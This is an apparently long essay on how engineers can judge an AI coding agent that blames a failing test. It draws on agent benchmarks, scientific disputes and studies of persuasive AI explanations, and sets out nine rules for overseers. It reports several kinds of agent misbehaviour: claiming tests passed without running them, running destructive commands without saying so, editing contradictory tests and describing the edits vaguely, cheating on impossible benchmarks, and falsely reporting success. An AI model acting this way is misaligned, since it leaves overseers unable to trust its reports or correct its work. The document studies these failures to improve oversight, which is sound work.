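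Agents are also poor at finding faults that no check has revealed. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 real software changes that each introduced a defect, which the project's developers later repaired. They asked eleven models to make the original change, then ran the tests from both the change and the repair. On average, the models completed the requested change 60.7% of the time, but did so without introducing the defect only 14.8% of the time. When the researchers described the defect, the models resolved 91.2% of cases.

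The comparison is somewhat harsh, because human developers and reviewers also missed every one of these defects, for a median of 88 days. Still, the jump to 91.2% is large. Agents can usually repair a fault once it is pointed out, and a failing test can do that. An agent that dismisses the failure as unrelated may be ignoring the information it needed to fix the fault.

Some agents don't report a problem at all. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* compared what coding agents did with what they said, counting runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed when it hadn't run any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, did one of these things in 5 of 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2, while most of the 14 set-ups never did.

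The same experiment gave agents instructions that contradicted the project's documentation. OpenAI's Codex followed them without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, while Claude Code never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Google's software and in all six in another company's. There were too few runs to give reliable rates, but the Gemini results suggest that the software around a model can affect what it reports, so a team shouldn't assume that a model will behave the same way in every tool.

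### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Sometimes the agent ought to say that the test is wrong. Researchers can create this situation by giving an agent a test that contradicts its instructions or another test. An honest agent will report that it can't satisfy both. An agent that passes all the tests anyway has probably worked around one of them.

In late 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, described one such experiment, in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in more than half of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

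A later trial with a small model produced a milder result. *Truthgate* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B small programming tasks, each with one faulty function and an added test that contradicted the others. The model never hid a failure in 36 runs, though with so few runs the true rate of hiding could be as high as about 8%. Under the first set of instructions, which didn't forbid changing the tests, the model edited the contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs and declared the job done. It disclosed the edit all nine times, but a monitor that looked only at its actions would have classed these runs as false reports.

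The model sometimes disclosed its edit with phrases such as "fixed a typo in the regression test". A reader would learn that the test had changed, but not that it had contradicted the rest of the task. If the test had been right and the code wrong, the same words would have hidden a serious fault. An engineer who reads such a phrase should look at the edit itself.

These experiments also show why an overseer shouldn't treat every complaint about a test as an excuse. If agents learn that "the test is wrong" is never an acceptable answer, some will probably make the broken test pass by other means, and the engineer will see no discrepancy.

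### How often the check is at fault

To judge such a complaint, an engineer needs to know roughly how often tests are wrong. Audits of AI benchmarks give several figures, but these are hard to compare.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified through an unusually careful review, in which three experts examined each of 1,699 problems and 500 were kept. The later audit still found about 82 flawed tasks among the 138 it covered, so at least 16% of the 500 were flawed.

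The estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken in SWE-Bench Pro, the successor, covers the whole benchmark. According to OpenAI, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks fails fewer than 20%, so if 30% of them are broken, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may be due to weak tests and others to copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A copied solution will pass even a test that requires one particular function name. A task can therefore be counted as broken even if its test doesn't reject correct work, and only a test that rejects correct work supports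 an agent's complaint.

FeatureArc's tests were better. Before using any task, Wang and colleagues checked that its tests failed on the project's real code from before each stage and passed on the code from after it. They then excluded seven of 100 candidate tasks for defects. Five had tests that required behaviour nobody had specified, one had a defective test suite, and one had a script that interfered with the agent's instructions. A further manual check reduced the set to 73.

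They also looked at cases where an agent's own tests had passed but the hidden tests had failed, when an agent might most plausibly blame the hidden tests. Wang inspected the first failed expectation in 60 of these cases. The instructions stated it outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code. The hidden test was fair in all 60 cases, so an agent would have been wrong to blame it, though in OpenAI's 138 tasks an agent would often have been right to do so.

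Flaky tests, which fail at random, are another source of false alarms. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* describes a project in which researchers ran the tests of 23 programs 10,000 times and found that 802 of 21,661 tests (3.7%) were flaky. Even 10,000 runs missed some. A test that fails once in 1,000 runs will pass 100 baseline runs in a row about 90% of the time, so a clean baseline doesn't rule out a flaky test.

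The same paper examined 86 flaky tests of whole programs. Each test had both passed and failed on the same version of the code. The researchers could identify a cause from the test's code and the log for only 42% of them. The rest needed evidence from further runs. An agent that names the exact cause of a random failure after one reading of the log may be right, but for more than half of these tests, the log and the code would not have been enough to establish the cause.

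| Checks | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | seriously flawed tasks among 138 that a model often failed | 59.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | broken tasks in the whole benchmark | about 30% |
| FeatureArc, candidate tasks | tasks excluded for defects after automatic checks | 7 of 100 |
| FeatureArc, final tasks | unfair expectations where an agent's own tests had passed | 0 of 60 |
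| Tests of 23 programs | tests that failed at random in 10,000 runs | 3.7% |

The engineer can't take a starting probability straight from this table, because most of the figures are shares of all tasks or tests, and the engineer needs to know how likely a test is to be at fault once it has failed. The two can differ widely. Even if only a few per cent of a project's tests are flaky, they can cause most of the failures, because sound tests rarely fail on working code. In the Chromium data, about 99% of the failures were flaky, but *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research that puts the share in large projects at 2% to 16%.

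Benchmarks also usually judge everyone's solutions with tests written for one programmer's solution. The shop's tests were written for its own code, so they are less likely to be unfair in that way but more likely to be out of date.

The figures still help rule out extreme starting assumptions. Given OpenAI's results, an engineer can't reasonably treat the chance of a faulty test as negligible just because experts have reviewed it. Figures for the average benchmark also give an agent little support for blaming a test that has already rejected the old code and accepted a known correct version.

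A better starting figure would come from the team's own records. If engineers had traced the causes of 50 recent test failures and found that the test alone was at fault in 15, they could start from about 30%, with a plausible range of roughly 19% to 44%. They would need to include failures that an agent had called unrelated, because the agent's explanation matters most in those cases, and the records would omit them if nobody had investigated.

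## How people and AI judges handle anomalies and excuses

The FeatureArc agents explained away most of the test failures they still had when they finished. Scientists treat surprising results in much the same way, at least at first. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar attended and recorded the weekly meetings of three leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analyses 12 of these meetings, which covered 165 experiments and 417 results. More than half of the results (223) contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists blamed the method for 196 of those (88%), suggesting for example that someone had used the wrong incubation temperature, and offered a theoretical explanation for the other 27.

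They then checked 154 of the unexpected results with more experiments, and 84 recurred. For these they gave 51 theoretical explanations and 33 methodological ones, so the share of theoretical explanations rose from 12% to 61%. The agents rarely checked, but the comparison is rough because a laboratory has far more time than an agent finishing a task.

Blaming the method first was reasonable. The scientists said in interviews that they knew how often experiments go wrong, and up to 70 of the 154 unexpected results they followed up didn't recur. But they never followed up 69 others. Repeating an experiment also can't expose a fault that every repeat shares, as OPERA's physicists found when they timed shorter pulses with the same badly connected fibre.

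Fugelsang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 32 students. The students read either that a red pill should improve people's mood or that it had no known way of doing so, and then saw 40 patients one at a time. When the theory gave no reason to expect an effect, students at first discounted strong evidence of one, but they took it more seriously as they saw more patients. After 40 patients, the theory no longer detectably affected how they weighed the data, though a study this small could easily miss a modest difference. Penner and Klahr used a version of Wason's number puzzle in which some of the answers were wrong, and found people equally good at spotting false hits and false misses.

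### Eight responses to an unwelcome result

*Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1992) proposed that people respond to data that contradict their theory in seven ways. Their 1998 paper, *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, added an eighth, professing uncertainty. This table applies the list to the agent whose email test fails, using invented replies.

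| Response | What the agent might report |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | nothing about the failure |
| Reject the data | "The test is flaky." |
| Profess uncertainty | "I can't tell whether this failure is genuine." |
| Exclude the data | "That test is about email, and my task was discounts." |
| Hold the data in abeyance | "The failure is genuine and I can't explain it yet, but the discounts are right." |
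| Reinterpret the data | "The total did change, because the tax rate changed last week." |
| Make a peripheral change | "The discounts are right, but the email rounds them wrongly." |
| Change the theory | "My discount calculation is wrong." |

Most of these responses can be right or wrong. The French physicist Ampère held one of his own awkward experiments in abeyance for over two years, until he could adjust his theory to explain it. One of Galileo's opponents looked through the telescope, admitted seeing mountains on the moon, and proposed that a perfectly smooth sphere of transparent crystal enclosed them. The list is more useful for showing what an explanation leaves out than for judging whether it is right. An agent that excludes a failure as "unrelated" gives the engineer no cause to test, whereas if it blames the tax rate, the engineer can look that up.

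In the 1992 experiment, 54 undergraduates read about the theory that a meteor impact killed the dinosaurs. Half saw extensive evidence for it and half saw a single piece. All then read evidence against it. In one example, a scientist used a small laboratory model to argue that an impact would have blocked all sunlight for 18 months and killed everything. Students rejected the contradictory evidence in 52 of 93 recorded responses (56%) and changed their theory in 29. Those who had seen more support rejected the contradictory evidence about as often as the others but changed their theory less often.

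Many of the rejections were good judgements. One student objected that a small rock in a laboratory couldn't represent the Earth, with its atmosphere, spin and gravity. Most geologists now accept that an impact caused the extinction or did much to cause it, so a high rate of rejection here isn't evidence of bad reasoning.

Chinn and Brewer also planted excuses in some of the texts. A third of the students read a reason to reject the evidence, for instance that small models of global events are unreliable, and another third read a reason to reinterpret it. Only two students in each group used the reason they were given. The rest relied mostly on what they already knew. This may be of some comfort to an overseer, although the students' excuse was buried in an earlier text, whereas an agent attaches its excuse directly to the failure.

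People can also find fault with very good data. In *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) gave some of 64 students a single sketchy result against the meteor theory. Others read a stronger version, in which scientists around the world had used two independent methods. It was designed to answer every objection that earlier students had raised. Average belief in the data was nearly the same for both versions, at 5.4 and 5.6 out of 10. Of the 16 students who rejected the stronger version, seven attacked one of the two methods and ignored the other.

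Chinn and Brewer later proposed, in *Models of data* (2001), that people evaluate data by trying to think of other causes for what happened. If so, their evaluation depends heavily on what they already know. An engineer who knows the mail server well can think of several reasons why the email test might fail, while one who has never seen it may have only the agent's reason to consider.

### Checking only what is unwelcome

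In Dunbar's laboratories, scientists usually went straight from an expected result to the next experiment. But if faulty methods were as common as the scientists believed, some of the 194 expected results were probably wrong too. Looking for errors only when a result is unwelcome is called asymmetric checking, and it can bias a body of work even if every correction is right.

Suppose mistakes have distorted 100 of a team's results, 50 in the direction the team hopes for and 50 against it. The team rechecks only the unwelcome results and corrects 40 of the 50 mistakes in them. It is left with 50 errors in its favour and 10 against, although it never altered a correct result.

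The American physicist Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops, and concluded that charge comes in equal units. His Austrian rival Felix Ehrenhaft disagreed. Chinn and Brewer recount that Ehrenhaft accused Millikan of improperly discarding data, and that Millikan replied that Ehrenhaft was mixing bad data with good. In 1913 Millikan had published 58 drops and described them as every drop he had studied over 60 days. The historian Gerald Holton later found many more in his notebooks, with comments such as "Beauty. Publish". Allan Franklin reworked the unused drops and found that they would hardly have changed the value, but nobody could have known that from the published paper.

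Millikan's value was still about 0.6% too low, because he had used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In a 1974 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman said that later measurements rose gradually when they should have gone straight to the right value. He said that physicists looked for something wrong when their number was well above Millikan's, and didn't look so hard when it was close. Feynman gave no figures, so his account is better as an illustration than as evidence.

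### Hiding the answer during the error hunt

Blind analysis is a remedy for asymmetric checking. Wood's blind trials hid the experimental condition from the observer, whereas in a blind analysis the researchers hide the final result from themselves until they have finished looking for mistakes. They might add a secret number to every measurement, cover the part of the data where a signal would appear, or mix in fake signals. They then calibrate the equipment, decide which data to exclude and estimate the uncertainties. Once they agree that the analysis is finished, they reveal the result, which they have usually committed to publishing whatever it is.

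The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured the magnetism of a particle called the muon. Two people outside the team set one of the experiment's clocks slightly off its normal rate and kept the setting secret. The analysts could still compare their methods and look for errors, but they couldn't tell whether a correction moved them towards the result they hoped for. They learned the setting in 2021, after finishing the analysis. In the invented example above, a team working this way couldn't pick out the unwelcome results. If it rechecked all 100 results, about 10 errors would remain on each side.

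Blind analysis can't reveal a fault that nobody thinks to look for. The OPERA team analysed its neutrinos blind, using out-of-date timing values until the method was settled. It still found them arriving early, because the loose fibre had affected the data. Blind analysis also doesn't protect against a mistake discovered after the result is revealed. The researchers have to correct it, but by then they know which way the correction will move the answer.

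A failing software test is hard to hide because its result is usually a single word. Before anyone runs an email test on new code, an engineer could ask a second agent to check the test for faults. The agent's criticisms then couldn't depend on the result, but it would miss problems that appear only during the run, such as a mail server being down.

### When the explanation comes from an AI

Overseers mostly judge explanations of someone else's results. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how much more a wrong AI verdict misleads people when a wrong explanation accompanies it. In the study, 589 people in the United States rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI verdict of true or false, which was wrong about half the time,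 and could revise their rating. Roughly half of the participants saw only the verdicts. The rest also saw a short explanation, which the researchers had chosen from several written by GPT-3, an old model. "Deceptive" here means only that the researchers had the model argue for the wrong verdict.

A wrong AI verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not measurably better protected. People who trusted AI more gave more weight to a verdict without an explanation, but adding an explanation affected them about as much as anyone else.

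Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards an honest explanation but three towards a deceptive one. The comparison between verdicts with and without explanations doesn't have this problem.

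Explanations had less effect when they were logically invalid, that is, when they wouldn't support the verdict even if every statement in them were true. "The email test is four years old" is invalid in this way, because an old test may still be sound. An engineer can notice that without knowing anything about the test.

The researchers' answer key may have contained a mistake. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also reports on trivia questions. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and its example of a deceptive explanation says that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the statement is false. The mistake may affect only the printed example, and the 2025 results leave out the trivia questions.

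Work from 2024 had already suggested that training could make this problem worse. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval and had people judge the answers under time limits. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming tasks.

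More recent experiments use models that reason at length before answering. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who could not check the model's answers. Showing them the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, made them accept more answers, both right and wrong.

The damage from such an explanation depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the explanation leads a person to accept 80% of answers instead of 60%, for right and wrong answers equally. If half of the answers are wrong, the person's overall accuracy stays at 50%. If only 10 in 100 are wrong, accuracy rises from 58% to 74%, because the person rejects 18 of the 90 right answers instead of 36. But they also accept eight of the ten wrong answers, up from six. A team that looks only at overall accuracy would conclude that the explanations help people judge answers.

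Explanations can help when they lead people to evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes studies in which explanations with links to sources reduced people's overreliance on AI, though few participants opened the sources. It also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong answers when the system displays its uncertainty.

### One adviser or two

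An engineer reading an agent's report hears only one side. Researchers call this consultancy and compare it with debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers. In the usual version of consultancy, researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which both human and AI judges were less accurate with one adviser than with two. With human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

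*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a 2024 finding that judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. Because the advisers were wrong half the time, accuracy could fall only if agreement rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. This design may exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, where a good agent is right far more than half the time. *Confirmation bias* tests a version of this setup called open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses its own answer.

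*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) asked judges for their answers before and after the arguments, so that knowledge they already had wouldn't count as a benefit of debate. Human judges improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6% after a debate, but were still wrong more than four times in ten. Judges with a single adviser showed no detectable change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate judges started lower, however, so they had more room to improve. The gain on related topics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be chance.

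As the title indicates, weaker AI models didn't correct their judgments in this way, so a cheap model may judge an expensive one's explanations poorly. One reason may be that weaker models struggle to work out what each explanation predicts, as models did in the experiments with simulated organisms.

### The account or the material behind it

An AI judge may do much better with the original material than with only an account of it. In a small experiment that one person ran and posted on an online forum, an AI judge looked for faults in another model's summaries. It caught an invented fact in 4 of 10 tries when it saw only the summary, and in all 10 when it also saw the original text. It never caught a summary that kept the facts but presented them in a misleadingly favourable way, even when it had the original. The tries were repeated runs on very few texts. The published results also don't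 show how often the judge accused an honest summary, which matters because a judge that accused every summary would also have scored 10 out of 10.

Another one-person project compared what web-browsing agents reported with the actual state of the page. Two models each tried each of four simple tasks 20 times. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent reported success on a task it hadn't completed, and it never admitted failure. A judge who saw only the reports would have found nothing wrong in those 91 runs. Nobody else has repeated the project, and the two models were well behind the best available.

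### Biologists checking agents' work

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes experts who could see much more. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do routine research tasks. The laboratory team set the tasks, let the agents run, and then examined their outputs and logs.

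In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent's results fell within the allowed margin, and the team at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the answer as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another set of flies, the shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

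No check had failed here, so the agent had no discrepancy to explain away. The benchmark tested the final numbers, and the fault was visible only in the procedure.

Ryo also showed Passi and Singh a quick check for another task, in which agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a graph one leg's trace should rise as the other's falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the graph will still look plausible if every label is attached to the wrong video frame. An agent can make this mistake by carelessly moving data between the programming languages Python, which numbers the first item in a list 0, and MATLAB, which numbers it 1.

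Reading the full record is slow even for an expert. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Checking that one line of output would take about half an hour of reading. Passi and Singh think asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They want software that lets a user click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it.

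### From paid participants to expert overseers

The people in Danry's experiment had no firsthand knowledge of most of the headlines' subjects, were paid about $11 an hour, and lost nothing by being wrong. An engineer knows the shop's software, can rerun the email test, and will have to deal with the customers if the total is wrong. Experts should therefore be harder to persuade with a bad explanation, and Chinn and Brewer's students show how readily people use what they already know.

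Expertise doesn't remove the other pressures, however. Dunbar's scientists were experts and still gave expected results little scrutiny. Real overseers also have longer records to review than paid participants do, and the agent they oversee is usually right. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Experiments in which half of the answers are wrong can't measure this complacency, since participants have constant reason to stay alert. The fieldwork has a similar limitation. Finding agents' mistakes was the biologists' research project, so they probably read the logs more carefully than a colleague who only wanted the fly speeds would.

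The effect of access to evidence seems most likely to carry over, because it depends less on who the judge is. The biologists knew how to average the speeds of a group of flies, but the agent's summary looked right to them until they examined how it had produced the numbers.

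## Working rules for judging an AI's explanation

Few overseers have time to read an agent's full record as closely as those biologists did. These nine rules are a quicker way to decide how far to believe an agent that blames a check, and what to do next. They come from the old scientific disputes, the Horizon case and the studies of agents. Some of the same cases show how an overseer could go wrong by applying the rules mechanically.

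### 1. Write the predictions down before looking

An explanation for one failure usually implies other things that someone can check. Before anyone checks, the overseer should have the agent write down what else should happen if its explanation is right, and which result would make it abandon the explanation. For example, an agent that blames the mail server for a failed email test could predict that the test will pass with a stand-in server. Le Verrier risked being wrong in the same way when he calculated where astronomers should look for Neptune.

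Some research agents already work this way. *EvoBelief* (2026) judges each rival hypothesis against the prediction fixed before the test. The agent in *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept several rival causal models, chose the experiment on which their predictions differed most, and recorded every prediction before running it. Using GPT-5.5 in simulated worlds with altered laws of physics, the agent scored 75.1% for its explanations, compared with 47.5% when it picked experiments at random. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the advance recording separately, so these scores are better evidence for choosing experiments that distinguish between explanations than for recording predictions first.

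Writing a prediction down in advance also makes it harder to hide if it fails. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), a study of how agent systems behave as their evidence gets worse, reports that its central prediction failed twice, in opposite directions. Without a written prediction, the researchers could probably have described either result as roughly what they expected. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends also fixing the model version, settings and exact prompts in advance, and disclosing any pilot runs.

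Testing a prediction of the explanation usually takes a few minutes. One successful prediction can mislead, though, as when a country doctor's sighting seemed to confirm Le Verrier's planet Vulcan, which does not exist. Some true explanations can no longer be tested, such as a two-second network fault that left no trace in the logs.

### 2. Run the check on the original material

The FeatureArc agents mostly skipped this baseline run. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), researchers reran each failing test on the original program and blamed the test if it failed there too. If it passed, they confirmed that the test ran the changed code before blaming the change. An engineer can make this second check with a coverage tool, which lists the lines that a test runs. If the email test never reaches the discount code, "unrelated" becomes more believable, although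 the two could still affect each other through shared data.

Outside software, the equivalent is to repeat the measurement with the supposed cause removed, as Wood did when he took away Blondlot's prism.

A baseline requires one more test run, which a machine can start without human approval. Baseline results led WebKit's checking system to wrongly attribute failures in already flaky tests to programmers. On a long job, the results can also be wrong in the agent's favour, because the "original" code may contain the agent's own earlier mistakes.

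### 3. Try inputs with known answers

The overseer should test the check with one input that ought to pass and one that ought to fail. Both are needed because a check that always gives the same result will still get one of them right. The conflict between Davis's measurements and the predictions lasted for more than three decades, according to CERN Courier. His tests with known amounts of argon were a large part of the reason to take his low count seriously throughout that period.

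Known inputs can mislead if they don't resemble the unknown one. The chemists who compared polywater's spectrum with about 100,000 known spectra had no entry for its mixture of impurities. In software, *Done, But Still Working* (2026) cites a finding that tests can accept incorrect repairs even if they fail on the original code and pass on a correctly repaired version.

The effort required depends on how easily someone can get a known answer. A calculator is enough for an email total, but Davis's tank would have needed a very expensive artificial neutrino source.

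### 4. Compare the fault with the discrepancy

A fault can explain a discrepancy only if it is large enough and pushes in the right direction. To explain Davis's low count, the extraction would have had to lose about two thirds of the argon, but it lost only 6% in his first good test. The agent's explanation that an imperfect simulation caused three missing hydrogen atoms would have failed the same comparison.

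Applying this rule takes a few minutes of arithmetic if the discrepancy is numerical. Many software tests report only "fail", but the error message often contains the two numbers that didn't match.

A wrong explanation can still match the data, as a cooler solar core would have matched Davis's count. Insisting on an exact match can also rule out the correct explanation. OPERA's loose fibre accounted for more than the reported gap, because a second fault partly cancelled its effect.

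### 5. Repeat with an independent check

The second check must not share the alleged fault, and someone other than the agent should choose it. The two neutrino counts at Sudbury, for example, needed neither argon nor cleaning fluid, so a fault in Davis's chemistry couldn't have affected them.

An agent that chooses its own check may build its misunderstanding into that check. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which gave agents open research problems, found that they sometimes accepted results despite contrary evidence. In one pattern, an agent kept trusting its own checker in later reviews without verifying that the checker covered the whole plan, so required experiments stayed missing.

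This is usually the most demanding of the rules. Davis waited about twenty years for a second working detector. An independent check also misled NASA's ozone team when the South Pole station supplied wrong figures. If two independent checks disagree, the overseer needs a third check or a way to test the first two with known inputs.

### 6. Log the dismissals and audit a random sample

Each dismissal may look reasonable when an overseer sees it alone, as the Post Office's dismissals did, so a log should record the test, the error message, the agent's explanation and anything people later found out. It takes almost no work to have software write most of the log.

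The audit takes more work. Suppose a team logs 200 dismissals in three months, picks 20 at random and traces the cause of each. At half an hour each, this takes ten hours. If three dismissals turn out to be false, the rate is about 15%, with a plausible range of 5% to 36%. If none do, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. The sample has to be random because people would otherwise pick the suspicious cases, and the resulting rate would be a poor estimate for the rest.

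A cluster of dismissals in the log doesn't always mean they were wrong, since one broken mail server can produce thirty correct dismissals in a week. Labels can also mislead. For example, Fujitsu's staff sometimes closed error reports under the wrong code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the cause software proposed separate from the cause a person has signed for.

### 7. Examine welcome results as hard as unwelcome ones

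An overseer who investigates only failures will miss most of the faults. In Wang and colleagues' data, about 900 faulty features came from attempts where the agent's last test run passed, compared with 201 from attempts where it failed.

Choosing better tests makes a passing result more reliable, but the agent's change can still be wrong. *Done, But Still Working* examined 893 runs by a small model, Qwen3.6-27B, in which the agent had passed a test it ran itself. When the agent had run the same test file that the graders used, 28% of its changes still failed the grading. When it had run other tests from the project, 40% failed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* looked at a sample of failed attempts in which the agent's last tests had passed and it had announced success. Half of those last test runs (93 of 184) had used the project's own test suite, so easy tests written by the agents don't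 fully explain the false successes.

Most results are welcome, so examining all of them could take more work than everything else on this list. A team could instead examine a random one in ten of the changes it is about to accept, as if each had failed a test. Failures deserve more of the time, though, if a project's failing tests are much stronger evidence of a fault than they were in FeatureArc. Equal scrutiny also can't expose a fault that every examination shares, such as OPERA's loose fibre.

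### 8. Repair a faulty check and run it again

Proving that the email test is broken doesn't show that the discount code works. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole programs from scratch, an AI judge, Claude Opus 5, examined the failures in 744 attempts. In 29 attempts it attributed at least one failure to the task, for instance to a test that was too strict. In 13 of those 29 it also attributed other failures to the model, so ignoring the unfair tests would have turned only 16 of the attempts into passes. The judge was one of the four models under test and may have missed some faulty tests. Even so, 13 out of 29 is a good reason not to approve work just because one complaint about a test was correct.

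NASA's ozone team followed this rule when it corrected its program and reprocessed the rejected readings.

An agent that repairs the test may make it agree with the agent's own mistake. The small model that "fixed a typo in the regression test" had actually removed a contradiction. Someone else should make the repair, or at least confirm that the repaired test still rejects a wrong total. If the change is too minor to justify the time needed for the repair, the engineer can place a few orders and read the emails instead.

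### 9. Allow "unexplained" as a verdict

A form that offers only "fault in the work" and "fault in the test" pushes people to guess. The experiments with simulated organisms showed that agents have the same weakness. A better option is to report a discrepancy without a known cause, as physicists can with the gallium shortfall.

People may label a failure "unexplained" as a polite way of dropping it, so each entry needs a reason, the name of the person responsible and a description of what would reopen it. The engineer still has to decide what to do, because labeling a failure "unexplained" doesn't mean the release is approved. The engineer might release the new discounts to 1% of customers and compare their emails with their bills, though this would cause some delay.

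### A gain that shrinks from 4 points to 0.5

Suppose an AI agent writes a program that it says improves the accuracy of a medical image classifier by 4 percentage points. A colleague writes a second program from the agent's description, reruns the experiment and finds a gain of 0.5. The agent replies that the colleague divided the data differently. This is a reasonable suggestion, since researchers train a classifier on one part of the data and measure it on another, and some divisions, called splits, are easier than others. (All the figures are invented.)

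Before any new runs, the engineer has the agent write down its prediction. If the split is the cause, both programs should gain about 4 points on the agent's split and about 0.5 on the colleague's. Two of the four combinations already have results, so the test needs only two more runs.

| | Agent's split | Colleague's split |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Colleague's program | 0.6 | 0.5 |

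Changing the split moves the gain by 0.1 or 0.2 points, while changing the program moves it by more than 3. The agent's explanation works only if the split accounts for all 3.5 points of the discrepancy, so it is wrong even if repeated runs of the same program vary by 0.3 points.

The table doesn't show which program is at fault. The agent's program may be letting test images slip into the training data, or the colleague may have left out a step that the description mentioned only vaguely. The engineer could give both programs the same images with the labels shuffled at random. Neither should do better than guessing, so a program that does is probably getting the answers improperly. If neither does, the engineer can swap parts between the programs, starting with the code that prepares the images, until swapping one part moves the large gain to the other program.

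If the agent's program had instead gained 4.0 points on its own split, and the other three combinations had each gained about 0.5, the likely fault would have been that the agent had tuned its program to that split. Its explanation would then have been partly right, but its claim of a general improvement would still have been wrong.

Both splits also come from the same collection of images. If it contains several images of each patient, both splits may put images of the same patient in the training and test data, and all four runs would share that fault. A test on images from new patients would avoid it.

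### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth running if the chance of a fault, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the cost of the check. Suppose the engineer would otherwise accept the agent's word, wrong email totals would cost the shop £2,000, and a baseline run costs £10 in staff time. The break-even chance is 10/2,000, or 0.5%, so even a 1% chance of a fault justifies the run. Having a colleague rewrite the discount calculation takes a day and costs £400, which raises the break-even chance to 20%. If the only possible harm is a crooked logo that would cost £50 to fix, the baseline run is worth running only if the chance of a fault is above 20%, and the rewrite is never worthwhile because it costs more than fixing the logo.

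These thresholds assume that the check is certain to find the fault. If it finds only half of such faults, they double.

The calculation is different for an engineer who would otherwise reject the work, because the check can save a needless search. If there is an 11% chance that the code is sound, and searching through sound code would waste £200, a check that could prove the code sound is worth at most £22.

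The loss is usually the hardest figure to estimate, and it has to include harm to other people. In the dispute at Lepton, the Post Office was claiming £76.09, and an extract from the audit record could cost several hundred pounds. That expense was more than the bill but small compared with the risk of ruining or prosecuting an innocent subpostmaster.

Overseers can't investigate every discrepancy, and under the threshold rule they aren't meant to, but some checks are quick enough to run every time. If an engineer had spent ten minutes on a baseline run for each of the 298 FeatureArc dismissals that lacked one, the work would have taken about 50 hours, or just over a minute for each of the 2,630 attempts. Software could have started the runs without the engineer. Independent rewrites for all 321 dismissals, at a day each, would have taken more than a working year. It makes sense to automate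 the baseline runs and save the rewrites for the few cases above the threshold.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests a similar division. Someone should rule out a fault in the test or its environment before blaming the agent. A provisional label from software is enough for a minor failure that goes away, but a person should sign any firm finding about the cause. The provisional labels should still be logged, because several minor failures may share one serious cause.

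### Do registers make agents change their minds?

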